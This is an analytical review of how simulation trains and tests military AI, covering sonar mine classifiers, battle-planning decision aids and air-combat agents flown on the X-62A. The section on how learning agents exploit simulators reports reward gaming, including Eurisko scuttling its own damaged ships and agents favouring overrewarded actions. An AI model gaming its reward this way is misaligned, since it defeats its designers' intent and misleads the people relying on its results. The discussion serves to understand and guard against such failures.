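Heslinga and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which TNO tested target injection on measured targets. The laboratory had recorded two dummy munitions with its sonar for finding objects buried in harbour beds, which works below 30 kilohertz. Both were aluminium cylinders, one a metre long and water-filled with an internal structure, the other 60 centimetres long and solid.

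The researchers simulated both dummies with finite-element models, which divide an object into many small pieces and calculate how each one moves when sound hits it and how it pushes on its neighbours. The models therefore include the sound that the metal gives off as it vibrates as well as the reflection from its surface. The team calculated more than 1,000 views, varying the direction of the sound, the burial depth and the sediment (sand or mud), and injected them into measured seabed data. They trained a classifier on these views and 400 to 500 measured pieces of clutter. The test set had 87 measured images of the dummies, including only 15 of the smaller one, and 153 other pieces of clutter.

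The experiment used two kinds of input. One was a synthetic aperture sonar image, the acoustic counterpart of a SAR image, which shows where the echoes come from. The other was a multi-aspect acoustic colour plot, which plots frequency against the angle at which the sound hits the object and uses brightness to show the strength of the echo.

The plot contains clues about an object's material that the outline does not, because a metal object rings differently from a rock of the same shape. Sound travels along an aluminium bar at about 5,000 metres per second, so as a first estimate the smaller dummy, which is 0.6 metres long, rings at 5,000 ÷ (2 × 0.6), or about 4,200 hertz, and at multiples of that.

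The classifier did only slightly worse on the measured dummies than on simulated ones when it used images, but much worse when it used acoustic-colour plots, even though the same finite-element models had produced the simulated images and plots.

Heslinga and colleagues found that the images had less noise relative to the signal than the plots, and lower entropy, meaning their values were less random. This is probably because the software forms an image by adding up echoes over many frequencies and positions, which averages out noise. The adding also hides errors that affect only a few frequencies, whereas the plot keeps every frequency separate. If the model's speed of sound in aluminium were 3 per cent too high, the sixth multiple of the ringing would move from 25 to 25.75 kilohertz, which would be visible in the plot but would hardly change the image. Another weakness of the plots was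 that turning the object changed the pattern itself, instead of only sliding it along the angle axis, because the passing sonar received echoes from only a limited range of angles.

The experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Every target in the training set was simulated and every piece of clutter was measured, so the classifier could have learned to recognise simulated echoes instead of munitions. It would then have done well on simulated dummies and badly on real ones, as it did with the plots. Injecting simulated rocks into the clutter would remove this shortcut.

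The result with images is encouraging, but the test used two simple cylinders whose dimensions TNO knew exactly. A bomb that has corroded on the seabed for eighty years is harder to model. The test also had only 87 targets. If a classifier found 80 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, and more if many images showed the same dummy in nearly the same position.

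### What a measured background hides

*Understanding Model Fidelity for Training Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Classifiers* offers some evidence on why injection might work. With US Navy funding, Blanford and Williams built a sonar that works in air, where experiments are cheaper and easier to control. A loudspeaker and four microphones moved along a rail and recorded plastic spheres on a smooth board, then a rough layer of plastic pellets without the spheres. They also simulated the spheres and the pellets separately, so they could lay any target over any background.

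They trained 14 small networks to distinguish simulated from recorded images, and converted each network's area under the ROC curve, *p*, into a score for how realistic the simulation appeared:

α = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 if the network can only guess (p = 0.5) and 0 if it is always right. A network with p = 0.9 scores 0.47.

The networks distinguished simulated from recorded spheres almost perfectly when the images showed only spheres. Most networks were less accurate when the researchers put the recorded pellets behind both kinds of sphere, although the sphere model was unchanged. A busy measured seabed may therefore hide some flaws in an injected target, so the target model could be simpler there.

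Blanford and Williams did not train a network to find targets, and they point out that simulated data may be useful even if a network can distinguish it from real data. Their combined images also lacked the shadow that a sphere would cast on the pellets. Simulating the whole scene can include such effects, but it requires a model of the seabed. *Improvement of Automatic Target Recognition Through Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2023) describes a fast simulator that models whole scenes with underwater munitions, including speckle and focusing errors.

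### Adapting a classifier to a simulated sea

Injecting simulated objects into old recordings doesn't help a ship that enters waters where nobody has recorded. In *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Approach for Underwater Target Classification*, Kuijf, van Heteren and colleagues (2024) examined whether simulating the new waters could prepare a classifier for them. They studied low-frequency active sonar, which navies use to find submarines many kilometres away.

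The TNO team simulated everything, including the sea, the noise and the objects. It used four sound-speed profiles, three for shallow water and one for deep water, each with four types of sediment and five depths, making 80 environments. Hollow, air-filled steel spheres 10 metres across represented submarines, and solid granite spheres of the same size represented clutter. Each environment had 600 spheres of each type, 2 to 15 kilometres from the sonar.

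The researchers trained some classifiers only on data from other seas, some on other seas and then on simulated echoes from the test sea, and some only on the test sea. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for the best type of classifier, a convolutional network, which looks for small local patterns. The unfamiliar feature of the test sea was its sound-speed profile in the top four rows and its sediment in the bottom four.

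| Test sea | Other seas only | Other seas, then this one | This sea only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, constant sound speed | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Shallow, winter | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shallow, summer | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Deep | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Coarse clay | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Medium silt | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Medium sand | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Very coarse sand | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

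Training on the right sea helped in every row, and training on other seas first added little or nothing. A support vector machine, a simpler method, scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on unfamiliar sound-speed profiles, hardly better than guessing. The differences between rows fit the physics. Clay made the task easier because it absorbs sound that would otherwise arrive as extra copies of the signal, and deep water did so because the copies arrive far apart.

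The advantage was less consistent when the unfamiliar feature was depth. At 100 metres, the network scored 0.68 after training on other depths and 0.81 after training on that depth alone. At 1,500 metres, training on other depths gave 0.94, and fine-tuning lowered this to 0.90, probably because the network had already trained on similar conditions at 1,000 and 2,000 metres, where the deep-water profile was the same. A navy with recordings from similar waters may not need to adapt its classifier.

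Kuijf and colleagues suggest using a ship's information about the local water and seabed to simulate targets there, then training the classifier on them. Their experiment cannot show that this would work at sea, because the same simulator produced all the training and test data, with no measured echoes. The simulated training conditions also matched the test conditions exactly, whereas a ship might have only yesterday's temperature profile and a rough map of the sediment. Fine-tuning on slightly inaccurate conditions could bring a smaller gain, or none.

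The team acknowledges that its targets and seas lack the imperfections of real ones, but expects the benefit of local data to hold in real conditions. That is plausible, since the effect of depth and sediment on an echo is well understood. The size of the benefit is much less certain. One way to learn more without going to sea would be to train the classifier on data with the wrong sediment or an outdated temperature profile and see how quickly the gain disappears.

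The steel spheres floated at random depths, while the granite ones always lay a metre above the seabed. A classifier could therefore have separated them partly by height rather than material, because height affects when the copies of an echo arrive. That cue would fail for a submarine close to the seabed.

### Lobster traps and the value of a few real targets

In *Utility of modeling and simulation in data-starved scenarios*, Park, Williams and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University ran a larger test on measured targets. They chose lobster traps because their seabed surveys contained hundreds of them. They simulated the traps with computer-drawn models, bending the wire frames by up to 2 centimetres to mimic damage from use. They also added noise, errors in the assumed speed of sound and small movements of the sonar.

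Each training set had 400 traps, ranging from all simulated to all measured. The clutter was always measured and consisted of about 286,000 pieces from four American sites. The test used 345 other measured traps. Training on measured traps alone gave the best results. The team then repeated the training without the simulated traps to see whether they had helped. For smaller networks, simulated traps tended to help only when there were very few measured ones, such as none or four. For networks with more capacity, adding simulated traps generally made the results worse.

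Even the deepest network was small, with only 3,941 adjustable parameters, compared with about 88 million in one that Moore and colleagues used. The network for which Park and colleagues show a benefit first averaged the image into blocks 6 centimetres wide, which removed the fine detail where simulated and real traps differed most clearly. In a separate test, networks became worse at telling simulated traps from real ones as the images became coarser. Covering the trap reduced their success more than covering the seabed did, so the simulation's main weakness was its model of the trap.

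These results look worse than TNO's, but TNO never trained a classifier on measured dummies, so it did not make the comparison in which the simulated traps did badly. The trap images were also sharper than TNO's, and a bent wire cage is harder to model than a cylinder. About 85 per cent of the measured traps came from one collection, so most of the training and test traps were recorded in the same waters. This favours training on measured data, and simulated traps might compare better in a sea where nobody had recorded any traps.

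A laboratory with hundreds of measured targets can also alter the images it already has, which is cheaper than simulating new ones. Moore and colleagues, one of whom works at a US Navy laboratory, tested twelve kinds of alteration. Randomly enlarging or shrinking the images raised one network's average precision from 0.75 to 0.85, and adding three more alterations raised it to 0.86. Enlarging an image changes the apparent size of a mine, so an alteration can help even if it is physically wrong. But the combination of four did not help a second network, and two of the other alterations, mixup and added speckle noise, made that network much worse. Simulated targets would have to help more than these simple changes do to justify the cost of a simulator.

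CMRE, NATO's research centre in La Spezia, is working on both measured and simulated data. According to its *Autonomous Naval Mine Warfare* (2026), it held a sea trial in October 2025 to collect data for automatic mine recognition, with 23 outside participants from seven NATO countries. It is also refining a physics-based simulator of mine-hunting sonar and developing a standard NATO format for exchanging sonar data. With a common format, a laboratory could more easily insert its simulated mines into seabed recordings from another country's waters.

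## Mission planning: learning from simulated battles

Researchers can't test software that advises a commander how to retake a village the way they test an image detector on photographs of real tanks. The battle hasn't happened yet, so there is no record of it to test against. If the commander follows the advice and wins, nobody learns how the other plans would have turned out.

Military staffs call each alternative plan a *course of action*. A *decision aid* is software that helps them compare plans, for example by estimating how long each would take. Records of real battles are rare, and past battles seldom resemble the next one, so the learned component of a decision aid usually has to train on simulated battles. The NATO task group MSG-189 dealt with AI in immersive simulation and in the analysis of courses of action.

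### From simulated battles to training data

A combat simulator starts from a scenario and applies a set of rules in small time steps. Random draws decide whether a soldier spots an enemy or a shot hits, so two battles that start the same way can end differently. An engineer runs the scenario many times, changes a parameter such as walking speed, and runs it again.

Three parameters with five values each make 125 versions of the simulator, and 100 runs of each version produce 12,500 battles. If each battle lasts ten hours and the program saves the situation every ten minutes, the dataset has 750,000 rows. Each row pairs what a commander could know at that moment, such as the number of houses taken, with a later result, such as the time still needed. The component learns the relation between the two. However, the dataset holds less information than its size suggests, because the 60 rows from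 each battle share one outcome and all the battles share one set of rules.

Heslinga and colleagues distinguish two ways of using such data. A laboratory can simulate many missions in advance and train a general decision aid on them, or a staff can start the simulator from the current situation during a mission. The second may give more accurate answers for the current battle, but it needs an accurate digital copy of the battlefield.

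If the attackers win 240 of 400 simulated battles, their estimated chance of winning is 60 per cent, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. More runs would narrow that margin, but the margin covers only random variation between runs, not errors caused by a wrong rule, such as one that never lets defenders retreat.

### TNO's test in a training village

Heslinga and colleagues looked for a way to judge a combat simulator against real movements. They used the log of an exercise in Marnehuizen, a Dutch village built for practising urban combat. Soldiers there fire lasers instead of bullets, and sensors register the hits. The system logs the position of every soldier and vehicle at regular intervals, along with shots, hits, kills and when soldiers board or leave a vehicle. In this exercise, the attackers entered over a bridge in the north-east and fought house to house until they had cleared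 the last houses in the west. The log covers 96 participants, including the vehicles and the defenders.

The TNO team kept its simulator simple. The defenders wander at random. The attacking commander sends each unit towards a zone between that unit and the centre of the enemy force, and the unit has to secure the closest building on the way. Each soldier inside a building adds to a progress bar, and the building is secured when the bar is full and no enemy is inside. Opponents open fire when they can see each other. The team varied the distance at which a soldier notices an enemy, the walking speed, and the chance that a shot succeeds. It treated each combination as a separate simulator.

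*Manoeuvre fidelity* is how closely the movements of simulated units match those of real ones. TNO measured it with a modified form of dynamic time warping, a method for comparing two sequences that may run at different speeds. The program matches points on the simulated route with points on the real one, and looks for the set of matches with the lowest total cost. In outline, each match costs

(1 − α) × distance between the two points + α × difference in time

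where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the timing counts. Suppose a simulated squad takes exactly the same route as the real one but first waits for half an hour behind a wall. With α at 0, the delay costs nothing. With a higher α, every match after the wait adds to the cost. A low total cost means high manoeuvre fidelity.

The team then trained a very basic decision aid on the battles from each simulator. It was a straight line that predicted the remaining time from one number:

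remaining time = a − b × houses secured

If a simulator's battles gave a = 10 hours and b = 15 minutes, the decision aid would predict five more hours of fighting after 20 houses. The researchers used each line to make predictions at many moments in the real exercise and calculated its average error. If simulators with realistic movements produced better predictions, a developer could tune a simulator by checking only its movements, without retraining the aid after every change.

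Manoeuvre fidelity was only weakly related to the quality of the predictions. Heslinga and colleagues measured the relation with Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was positive for every value of α and highest when α was near 0, but they describe the values as quite low. They attribute this partly to random events that send simulated battles in different directions, and they leave open whether the measure is good enough to help a developer. In their closing discussion they call the quality of the decision aid "directly related" to the fidelity of the simulation, which is a stronger claim than the low correlations support.

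### Thousands of positions and one mission time

The exercise recorded many positions from its 96 participants, which is useful for studying how soldiers move, but it produced only one mission time, which is what the decision aid has to predict. The researchers used this same exercise to measure fidelity, look for the best α and test the predictions. The results could differ in another village or against a more determined defender. Heslinga and colleagues acknowledge that more data would be better and that α should be tested on several simulators. Their first results with a second simulator suggest values between 0 and 0.4.

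The decision aid was also too simple to test the simulator well. Before the first house falls, the predicted remaining time is just *a*, which is roughly the average length of the simulated battles. A simulator that gets the total duration right will therefore produce a fairly good aid, even if the duration is right only because two errors cancel, such as soldiers walking too fast but winning firefights too slowly.

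Oddly, the best α for predicting mission time gives timing almost no weight. With α at 0, soldiers who took the right streets at half the right speed would score nearly as well as those who moved at the right speed. This may be because settings that put soldiers in the right streets also tend to produce realistic firefights, and the firefights determine most of the mission time, though the experiment doesn't test this.

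The length of the real mission is also in some doubt. According to the paper's text, the house-to-house battle lasted 20 hours, and the log of the soldiers' movements covers the same 20 hours. But the graph that compares simulated mission times with the real one uses 9 hours as the "actual mission's time", and the paper does not explain the difference. The 9-hour figure might leave out pauses or preparation. If it is wrong, a simulator that matches it exactly ends its battles 11 hours too early, and the team would need to choose α again.

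A better test would tune the simulator on some exercises and predict the duration of others. The exercise recordings needed for this may become easier to use. The Dutch army has a project with the British company Cervus to get more out of its training data, according to Army Technology's *DSET 2025 Dutch Army update on training data exploitation*, although the project is meant to improve the reviews troops hold after exercises.

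Even a simulator that predicted every exercise correctly would still be untested on real combat. In exercises that use lasers instead of live fire, soldiers may run across a street that they would avoid under real fire, and a laser cannot bring down a wall.

### Learning behaviour from people

TNO's simulated defenders wandered at random because someone had to write a rule for their behaviour, and random movement was easy to write. An alternative is to learn the behaviour of simulated forces from recordings of people. In *Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)*, Burger, Schadd and de Reus (2022) tried this with the crews of NASAMS, a ground-based air defence system. Their data came from a large missile defence exercise in 2021, in which mostly real crews fired simulated missiles at mostly simulated aircraft.

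The log contained 543 missile launches, which the researchers grouped into 317 salvos. They made 5,537 examples from the situations in the roughly ten minutes before each salvo. The models learned to predict how long a crew would wait before firing, how many missiles it would use and which launcher it would choose. Some were decision trees, which a person can read as a series of yes-or-no questions, so an instructor could use them to discuss a crew's decisions. Others were more precise but harder to explain. The team considers the performance "quite reasonable", but the data are classified and the team published only a general summary of the results.

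The log recorded the exact position of every simulated aircraft, whereas the crews saw radar estimates of those positions. A model trained on the exact positions may therefore attribute a late shot to caution when the crew had not yet seen the target.

Burger and colleagues also doubt that a behaviour model built for one simulator can often be reused in another, because the model depends on the simulator's time steps and the information it provides. Engineers cannot simply combine models of individual soldiers into a model of a platoon either, because small errors may grow. For example, if an attack needs three squads in position at the same moment, and each squad's model gets this right 90 per cent of the time, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

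### MAIDEN: a network trained on simulated plans

NATO's Modelling and Simulation Centre of Excellence in Rome has a more ambitious project called MAIDEN (Military Artificial Intelligence for Decision-making Experimentation in NATO). The project is meant to train a neural network on simulated operations to recommend a course of action. Italy leads the centre, and the Czech Republic, Germany and the United States also take part.

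NATO M&S COE's *2023 Annual Review* (2024) describes an early version of the design, from before the project was named. The centre would start with SWORD, a commercial simulator in which units fight according to built-in models. At the start of each simulated operation, a program writes a file for every unit with its fuel, ammunition, sensors, weapons, casualties, fatigue, mission and posture. It then saves only what changes at each time step, to keep the data manageable. A separate folder holds the results of each course of action, and the network uses these to learn which plans turn out well. Specialised programs could add the effects of electronic warfare, chemical hazards or weather.

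At that stage, the designers had worked out how to get data out of the simulator but not how to feed data back into it. They eventually wanted a system that would "predict" the best course of action from its experience of similar situations, at first for training and ideally for planning real operations. All of that experience would come from simulators, so if SWORD underestimates how much a minefield delays a battalion, the network will learn to recommend routes through minefields.

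In July 2025, Lieutenant Colonel Piergiorgio Ventura, who heads concept development at the centre, described the method at a conference in Bristol. According to Naval Technology, the simulator would run a scenario hundreds of times with a few parameters changed, such as how a force uses its drones, and the network would identify the best use. The article still described MAIDEN as an emerging concept.

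By early December 2026, the centre had published no results from a trained MAIDEN network, and therefore no comparison with an exercise or a real operation. NATO M&S COE's *2025 Annual Review* (2026) has articles on chemical hazards, cyber warfare and intelligent agents in wargames, but none on MAIDEN. The centre may have newer unpublished work, since it plans to release its next review in early 2027.

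### SAGA and language models in wargames

A sister project, SAGA (Scenario Automated Generation using AI), deals with the starting situation. Before a simulated battle can begin, staff must spend a lot of time deciding where the forces, roads, power stations and refugees are. NATO M&S COE's *SAGA Project* describes a large language model that would collect online information about an area and enter it into WISDOM, the centre's map-based wargaming platform. The user would ask for a situation in a certain region and receive a map filled with political, military, economic and social data. The programme for the centre's September 2025 forum included a presentation on SAGA by the centre's staff (NATO M&S COE, 2025).

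The centre's earlier design also mentions using generated scenarios to feed other AI-driven simulations. That could make training much more varied for a network like MAIDEN's, and variety was valuable in the radar and camera experiments. However, a language model's output can contain false details worded as confidently as true ones. If a scenario gives the wrong load limit for a bridge, simulated tanks may cross a river that real tanks could not, and every later outcome is wrong. Checking hundreds of generated scenarios by hand would use up much of the time saved.

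NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tested language models as wargame players and assistants in November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three rounds. In the first, AI played the whole game by itself and produced a coherent story, but made critical procedural errors. In the second, it helped human players and was good at teaching the rules, but less good at applying them accurately. In the third, it followed the rules significantly better after the organisers had rewritten them in a more structured format.

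A commander who read only the story from the first round might have found it convincing. Comparing the moves with the rules exposed the errors, and a program can do much of that checking. Problems are harder to notice when an agent follows every rule but the rules are wrong.

### How a learning agent exploits a simulator

A reinforcement learning agent learns only from its score and has no separate standard for judging whether an attack is sensible. It therefore tends to favour any action that the simulator rewards too generously, and the more it trains, the more likely it is to find such actions.

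TNO's progress bar shows how this could happen, although TNO did not train an agent on it. Suppose each soldier in a house adds 1 per cent to the bar per minute, so ten soldiers secure the house in ten minutes and fifty do it in two. If an agent's score depends on how quickly the first house falls, it will learn to send all fifty through the same front door, because the simulator does not model crowding or a shell that could hit them all at once. The simulator may have been adequate for estimating how long an ordinary attack takes, since nobody would try this in one.

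NATO's planning projects have not published an example of learning from simulated battles, but a well-known one comes from a commercial wargame. In 1981, the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a national tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships on a fixed budget, under long and detailed rules. Lenat's program Eurisko improved its designs by fighting simulated battles, while Lenat reviewed the results and steered the search. Most players built fleets that resembled real navies, but Lenat won with Eurisko's design, a large number of slow, heavily armed ships that hardly manoeuvred.

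The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that a fleet's agility mattered. Damaged ships made a fleet less agile, so Eurisko sank its own damaged ships and won again. Both strategies were legal in the game. A real admiral who sank every damaged ship with its crew would soon run out of ships and sailors, but the rules gave crews no value beyond the battle.

The same problem arises without a learning agent whenever a staff picks the highest-scoring of many simulated plans. Suppose 100 plans all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the simulator's rules make each plan's estimated rate too high or too low by a different amount, typically 10 percentage points. The plan with the highest score will then appear to succeed about 75 per cent of the time, only because its estimate has the largest upward error. Searching through 10,000 plans instead of 100 makes the overestimate larger.

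Developers can reduce the problem by varying the doubtful rules during training, so that a trick that depends on one of them no longer works reliably. They can also run the winning plan in a second simulator built by another team, or ask experienced officers why it works. The officers shouldn't reject a plan just for being unusual, since a good search sometimes finds plans that are surprising but sound. If they can trace the plan's advantage to a gap in the rules, the developers can fix the gap and train again. Agents that control aircraft have similar problems, but a test flight can expose some of them.

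### Exploring options without predicting battles

A staff under time pressure may work out only a few courses of action in detail. A simulator can run hundreds overnight, including some that nobody would have suggested, and show that in one of them the force runs out of fuel on the second day. That is useful even if the predicted casualties are wrong, because the staff can check the fuel calculation by hand.

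Simulations can also show which unknown matters most. Suppose plan A takes 8 hours and plan B takes 10 if the defenders notice attackers at 100 metres, but A takes 13 hours and B takes 11 if they notice them at 200 metres. Even if the exact hours are unreliable, the staff has a reason to find out whether the defenders have night-vision equipment before choosing a plan. The staff would miss this if a decision aid reported only "plan A, 8 hours".

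Comparisons between plans are often more reliable than forecasts for a single plan, because some errors affect all plans equally. If simulated soldiers walk 20 per cent too fast in every plan, the ranking may still be correct. It may be wrong if an error favours one plan, such as a missing minefield on its route.

A prediction such as "70 per cent chance of success" is much harder to justify. The result of one battle could not refute it. To distinguish a true success rate of 70 per cent from 50 per cent by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need the results of nearly 50 comparable battles. Wars seldom provide that many, and opponents adapt between battles.

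Researchers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can measure walking speeds, detection distances and hit rates in trials, and check that the simulator reproduces them. But trials can't show when a frightened platoon would surrender, and a simulator can reproduce every measurement and still get the battle wrong. Researchers can also simulate a whole historical battle, but the records are incomplete, and a modeller who knows who won can adjust the unknown inputs until the result fits. Bruzzone, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Synthetic Data Generation for Military Decision Support Enhancement*, call comparison with real data crucial when making synthetic data by simulation. However, they rank generative methods by scoring qualities such as realism and ease of use from 1 to 5, and do not test any decision aid against real outcomes.

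NATO is buying more of these tools. In April 2026, NATO DIANA (2026), the alliance's accelerator for new defence technology, asked companies for AI that improves planning, simulation and wargaming. It selected ten, each of which receives 100,000 euros and is due to demonstrate its software in December 2026, according to Hadean, one of the ten. These demonstrations can show whether a staff works faster with the software, but not whether the plans it recommends would succeed against a real opponent.

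NATO's exercise organisers also want speed. Magnuson (2026), in *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation*, reports that assessing a major command exercise takes 200 to 250 people, and that the head of the Joint Warfare Centre, Major General Ruprecht von Butler, believes AI could reduce this to 20 or 30. He added that assessment still requires human judgement.

These exercises could also provide some of the missing evidence. A staff could record the decision aid's forecasts before each exercise, including how long each phase will take and which units will run short of supplies, and score them afterwards. A single exercise would test dozens of forecasts, though they would not be independent. After ten exercises, the staff would at least know whether the aid predicts better than an experienced planner working from a map.

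## Air combat: flying agents trained in a simulator

An *agent* here is a learned component that chooses an aircraft's manoeuvres. Engineers can load an agent into a real aircraft and check whether it flies as it did in the simulator. Two allied efforts have done this. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, began with simulated dogfights in 2020 and moved to a modified F-16 in 2022. In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew its Gripen E fighter with Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing.

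### How an agent learns to fly

The best documented of these agents learned by reinforcement learning, using the scores from its own attempts. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes this agent, which Lockheed Martin entered in the 2020 contest. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received numbers describing the two aircraft and returned settings for the flight controls and throttle. The simulator calculated the resulting forces, moved the aircraft accordingly and gave a score, which was higher when the agent was well placed to shoot.

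Training shifts the agent's adjustable numbers towards actions that lead to a high total score,

total = r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …

where each r is the score at one step and γ, slightly below 1, sets how much later scores count. At 50 decisions per second, a gun shot half a minute away is 1,500 steps off. If γ is 0.99, that shot has less than a millionth of its full weight. If γ is 0.999, it keeps about 22 per cent. An agent trained with the lower value may take a good position now that loses the fight 30 seconds later.

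Lockheed Martin's team made the problem easier by splitting it. Several networks each learned one style of flying, such as staying behind the opponent or shooting aggressively, and another network learned when to switch between them.

The agent also needs an opponent to train against. In *self-play*, which Helsing used for Centaur, the agent fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. This requires no recordings of human pilots, but the agent may never face a tactic that its copies did not discover.

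### Five simulated dogfights in 2020

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) explain in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that DARPA set up the trials to find out whether agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres at all. Their laboratory, Johns Hopkins APL, built the simulator and practice opponents. In the final, on 20 August 2020, an agent from the small contractor Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to APL.

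The simulator gave the agents information that no fighter has. Each agent received its opponent's position, speed and orientation without sensor noise, even when its own wing would have blocked the view. The simulator also simplified the gun, which damaged an opponent while it was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of where the attacker's nose pointed.

Heron's agent won by flying straight at its opponent and shooting, which GTRI, a research institute that also competed, describes as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots. GTRI took this as a sign of the agent's skill, but it probably also reflects the simulator, where a near-collision at full speed put nobody at risk. The pilot fought in virtual reality, where fighter pilots don't usually train. DARPA wanted to know whether a network could learn to manoeuvre and aim under these rules, and the contest showed that it could,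 but it was poor evidence of who would win in real aircraft.

### Four stages of testing

Developers can introduce the real world one part at a time, so that a new failure points to the part they have just added.

| Stage | What is real | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The trained agent | Poor tactics and failures from unusual starting positions |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the aircraft's computers and connections | Slow calculations, delayed signals, mismatched units |
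| Flight against a simulated opponent | Also the aircraft and the air | Wrong aerodynamics or engine response, noise in the aircraft's own measurements |
| Flight against a real opponent | Also the other aircraft and its pilot | Errors in tracking the opponent, unfamiliar human tactics |

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, the agent runs on the computer that will be used on the aircraft, while a simulator feeds that computer artificial signals. Suppose an opponent 900 metres away crosses in front of the agent at 200 metres per second. If the position data are a tenth of a second old, the opponent has moved 20 metres since. The gun's one-degree zone reaches only 16 metres to either side at that distance, so an agent that points exactly at the reported position scores no hit, although the same manoeuvre would have worked in a simulator without delay.

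In the third stage, the agent flies a real aircraft in empty airspace against a virtual opponent whose position a computer generates. This removes the risk of collision. The opponent also behaves exactly as it did in the simulator, so if the agent now flies badly, engineers can look for the cause in the aircraft or the air.

Even in the last stage, the weapons are usually simulated. The aircraft do not fire real missiles at each other, so a computer calculates whether each shot would have hit. If its missile model overestimates the chance of a hit, the agent can win both in the simulator and in the air because of the same error. Only separate missile trials would reveal it.

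### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 that the US Air Force rebuilt to imitate other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which had begun with the simulated contest, first loaded their agents into it in early December 2022 and flew several times over several days. SpaceWar's longer version of the announcement, *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), reports that the agents came from four developers, flew with a safety pilot aboard and met simulated opponents from varying starting conditions. DARPA skipped a planned intermediate phase with small-scale aircraft. Its programme manager reported some differences from the simulation but no major problems.

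DefenseScoop (2024) reports that by September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights and the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers sometimes uploaded new AI software while the aircraft was in the air (Defense News, 2024). The flights therefore tested many successive versions of the software, and an analyst cannot add them up as if they had tested a single agent.

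In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, the team started with defensive manoeuvres and then moved to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in a little over a second.

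The most specific public account of what went wrong is *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, the developer that bought Heron Systems in 2021. According to the company, simulation and flight did not match exactly, and pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, behavior that recalls the head-on attacks of 2020. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and the engineers built it into the training.

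A rule of this kind might limit closing speed to the distance divided by ten seconds. The agent could close at 90 metres per second from 900 metres away, but only at 30 metres per second from 300 metres, and it would lose points in training whenever it went faster. Shield AI says that precision and safety improved immediately, but gives no figures with that statement. The simulator had presumably been rewarding the behaviour, much as a planning simulator can reward a bad tactic.

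Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the X-62A had beaten the human-flown F-16. They said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely in air combat. The 21 flights, which involved increasingly demanding manoeuvres, are reasonable evidence that they can, but no evidence that the agents fight better than people.

The flights also kept one of the simulator's main advantages, since the agent did not have to find its opponent with its own sensors. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot notes that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors or face contested environments and non-cooperative adversaries. Without a radar, the agent most plausibly received its opponent's position by radio from the opponent's own navigation system. Such data contain delays and small errors, but an enemy would not send them.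 The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the aircraft.

Tests continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE* programme page. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that on 2 May Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the front seat while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. The ride showed how much confidence the Air Force had in the aircraft and its safety arrangements, but a single flight with a passenger adds little to the test record.

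### Measuring the step from simulator to flight

A later project on the same aircraft, Have Remy, studied the sim-to-real gap. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. According to BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, the engineers first adjusted an F-16 simulator to match the X-62A's aerodynamics and control software, then checked that the agent behaved the same way in hardware-in-the-loop tests. Finally, they flew more than 100 test points and compared the agent's decisions at each with those in simulation.

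Comparing matched test points in simulation and flight is a better way to judge a simulator than a dogfight. A dogfight ends in a win or a loss, and an agent can win with a poor manoeuvre if its opponent makes a worse one. The comparison shows where simulation and flight differ, for instance if the agent always starts its turn half a second later in the air. Aerospace America reports that the participants wanted to find out whether their method let agents move successfully from simulation to real flight, and that all agreed it did. Their agreement is some evidence, since several of them were trained to evaluate aircraft, but measurements of the remaining differences would be stronger evidence.

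Lockheed Martin said its engineers could test software updates in hours and feed lessons from each flight back into the AI system (The Aviationist, 2026). This speeds up development, but engineers then need new flights to check a corrected simulator, just as they need new images to check a detector tuned on its test images.

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa also flew an agent on the L-29, a small jet trainer. They ran eight test cases per flight, including head-on fights, approaches from other angles and missile defence. Lockheed Martin reported "clean sim-to-real transfer", and the university's Tom Schnell said the complete system performed even better in flight than in simulation. If the difference was noticeable, the simulator was inaccurate, and in another manoeuvre the same error could lead the system to perform worse than predicted.

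### Safety limits outside the agent

The X-62A's pilots could let unproven software fly because a separate system monitored the aircraft. The Air Current reports that this system's "safety trips" cover more than 200 limits. It also reports that the system's core dates from the late 1990s and did not change when the Air Force installed machine-learning equipment in 2022. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software and returns control to the safety pilot.

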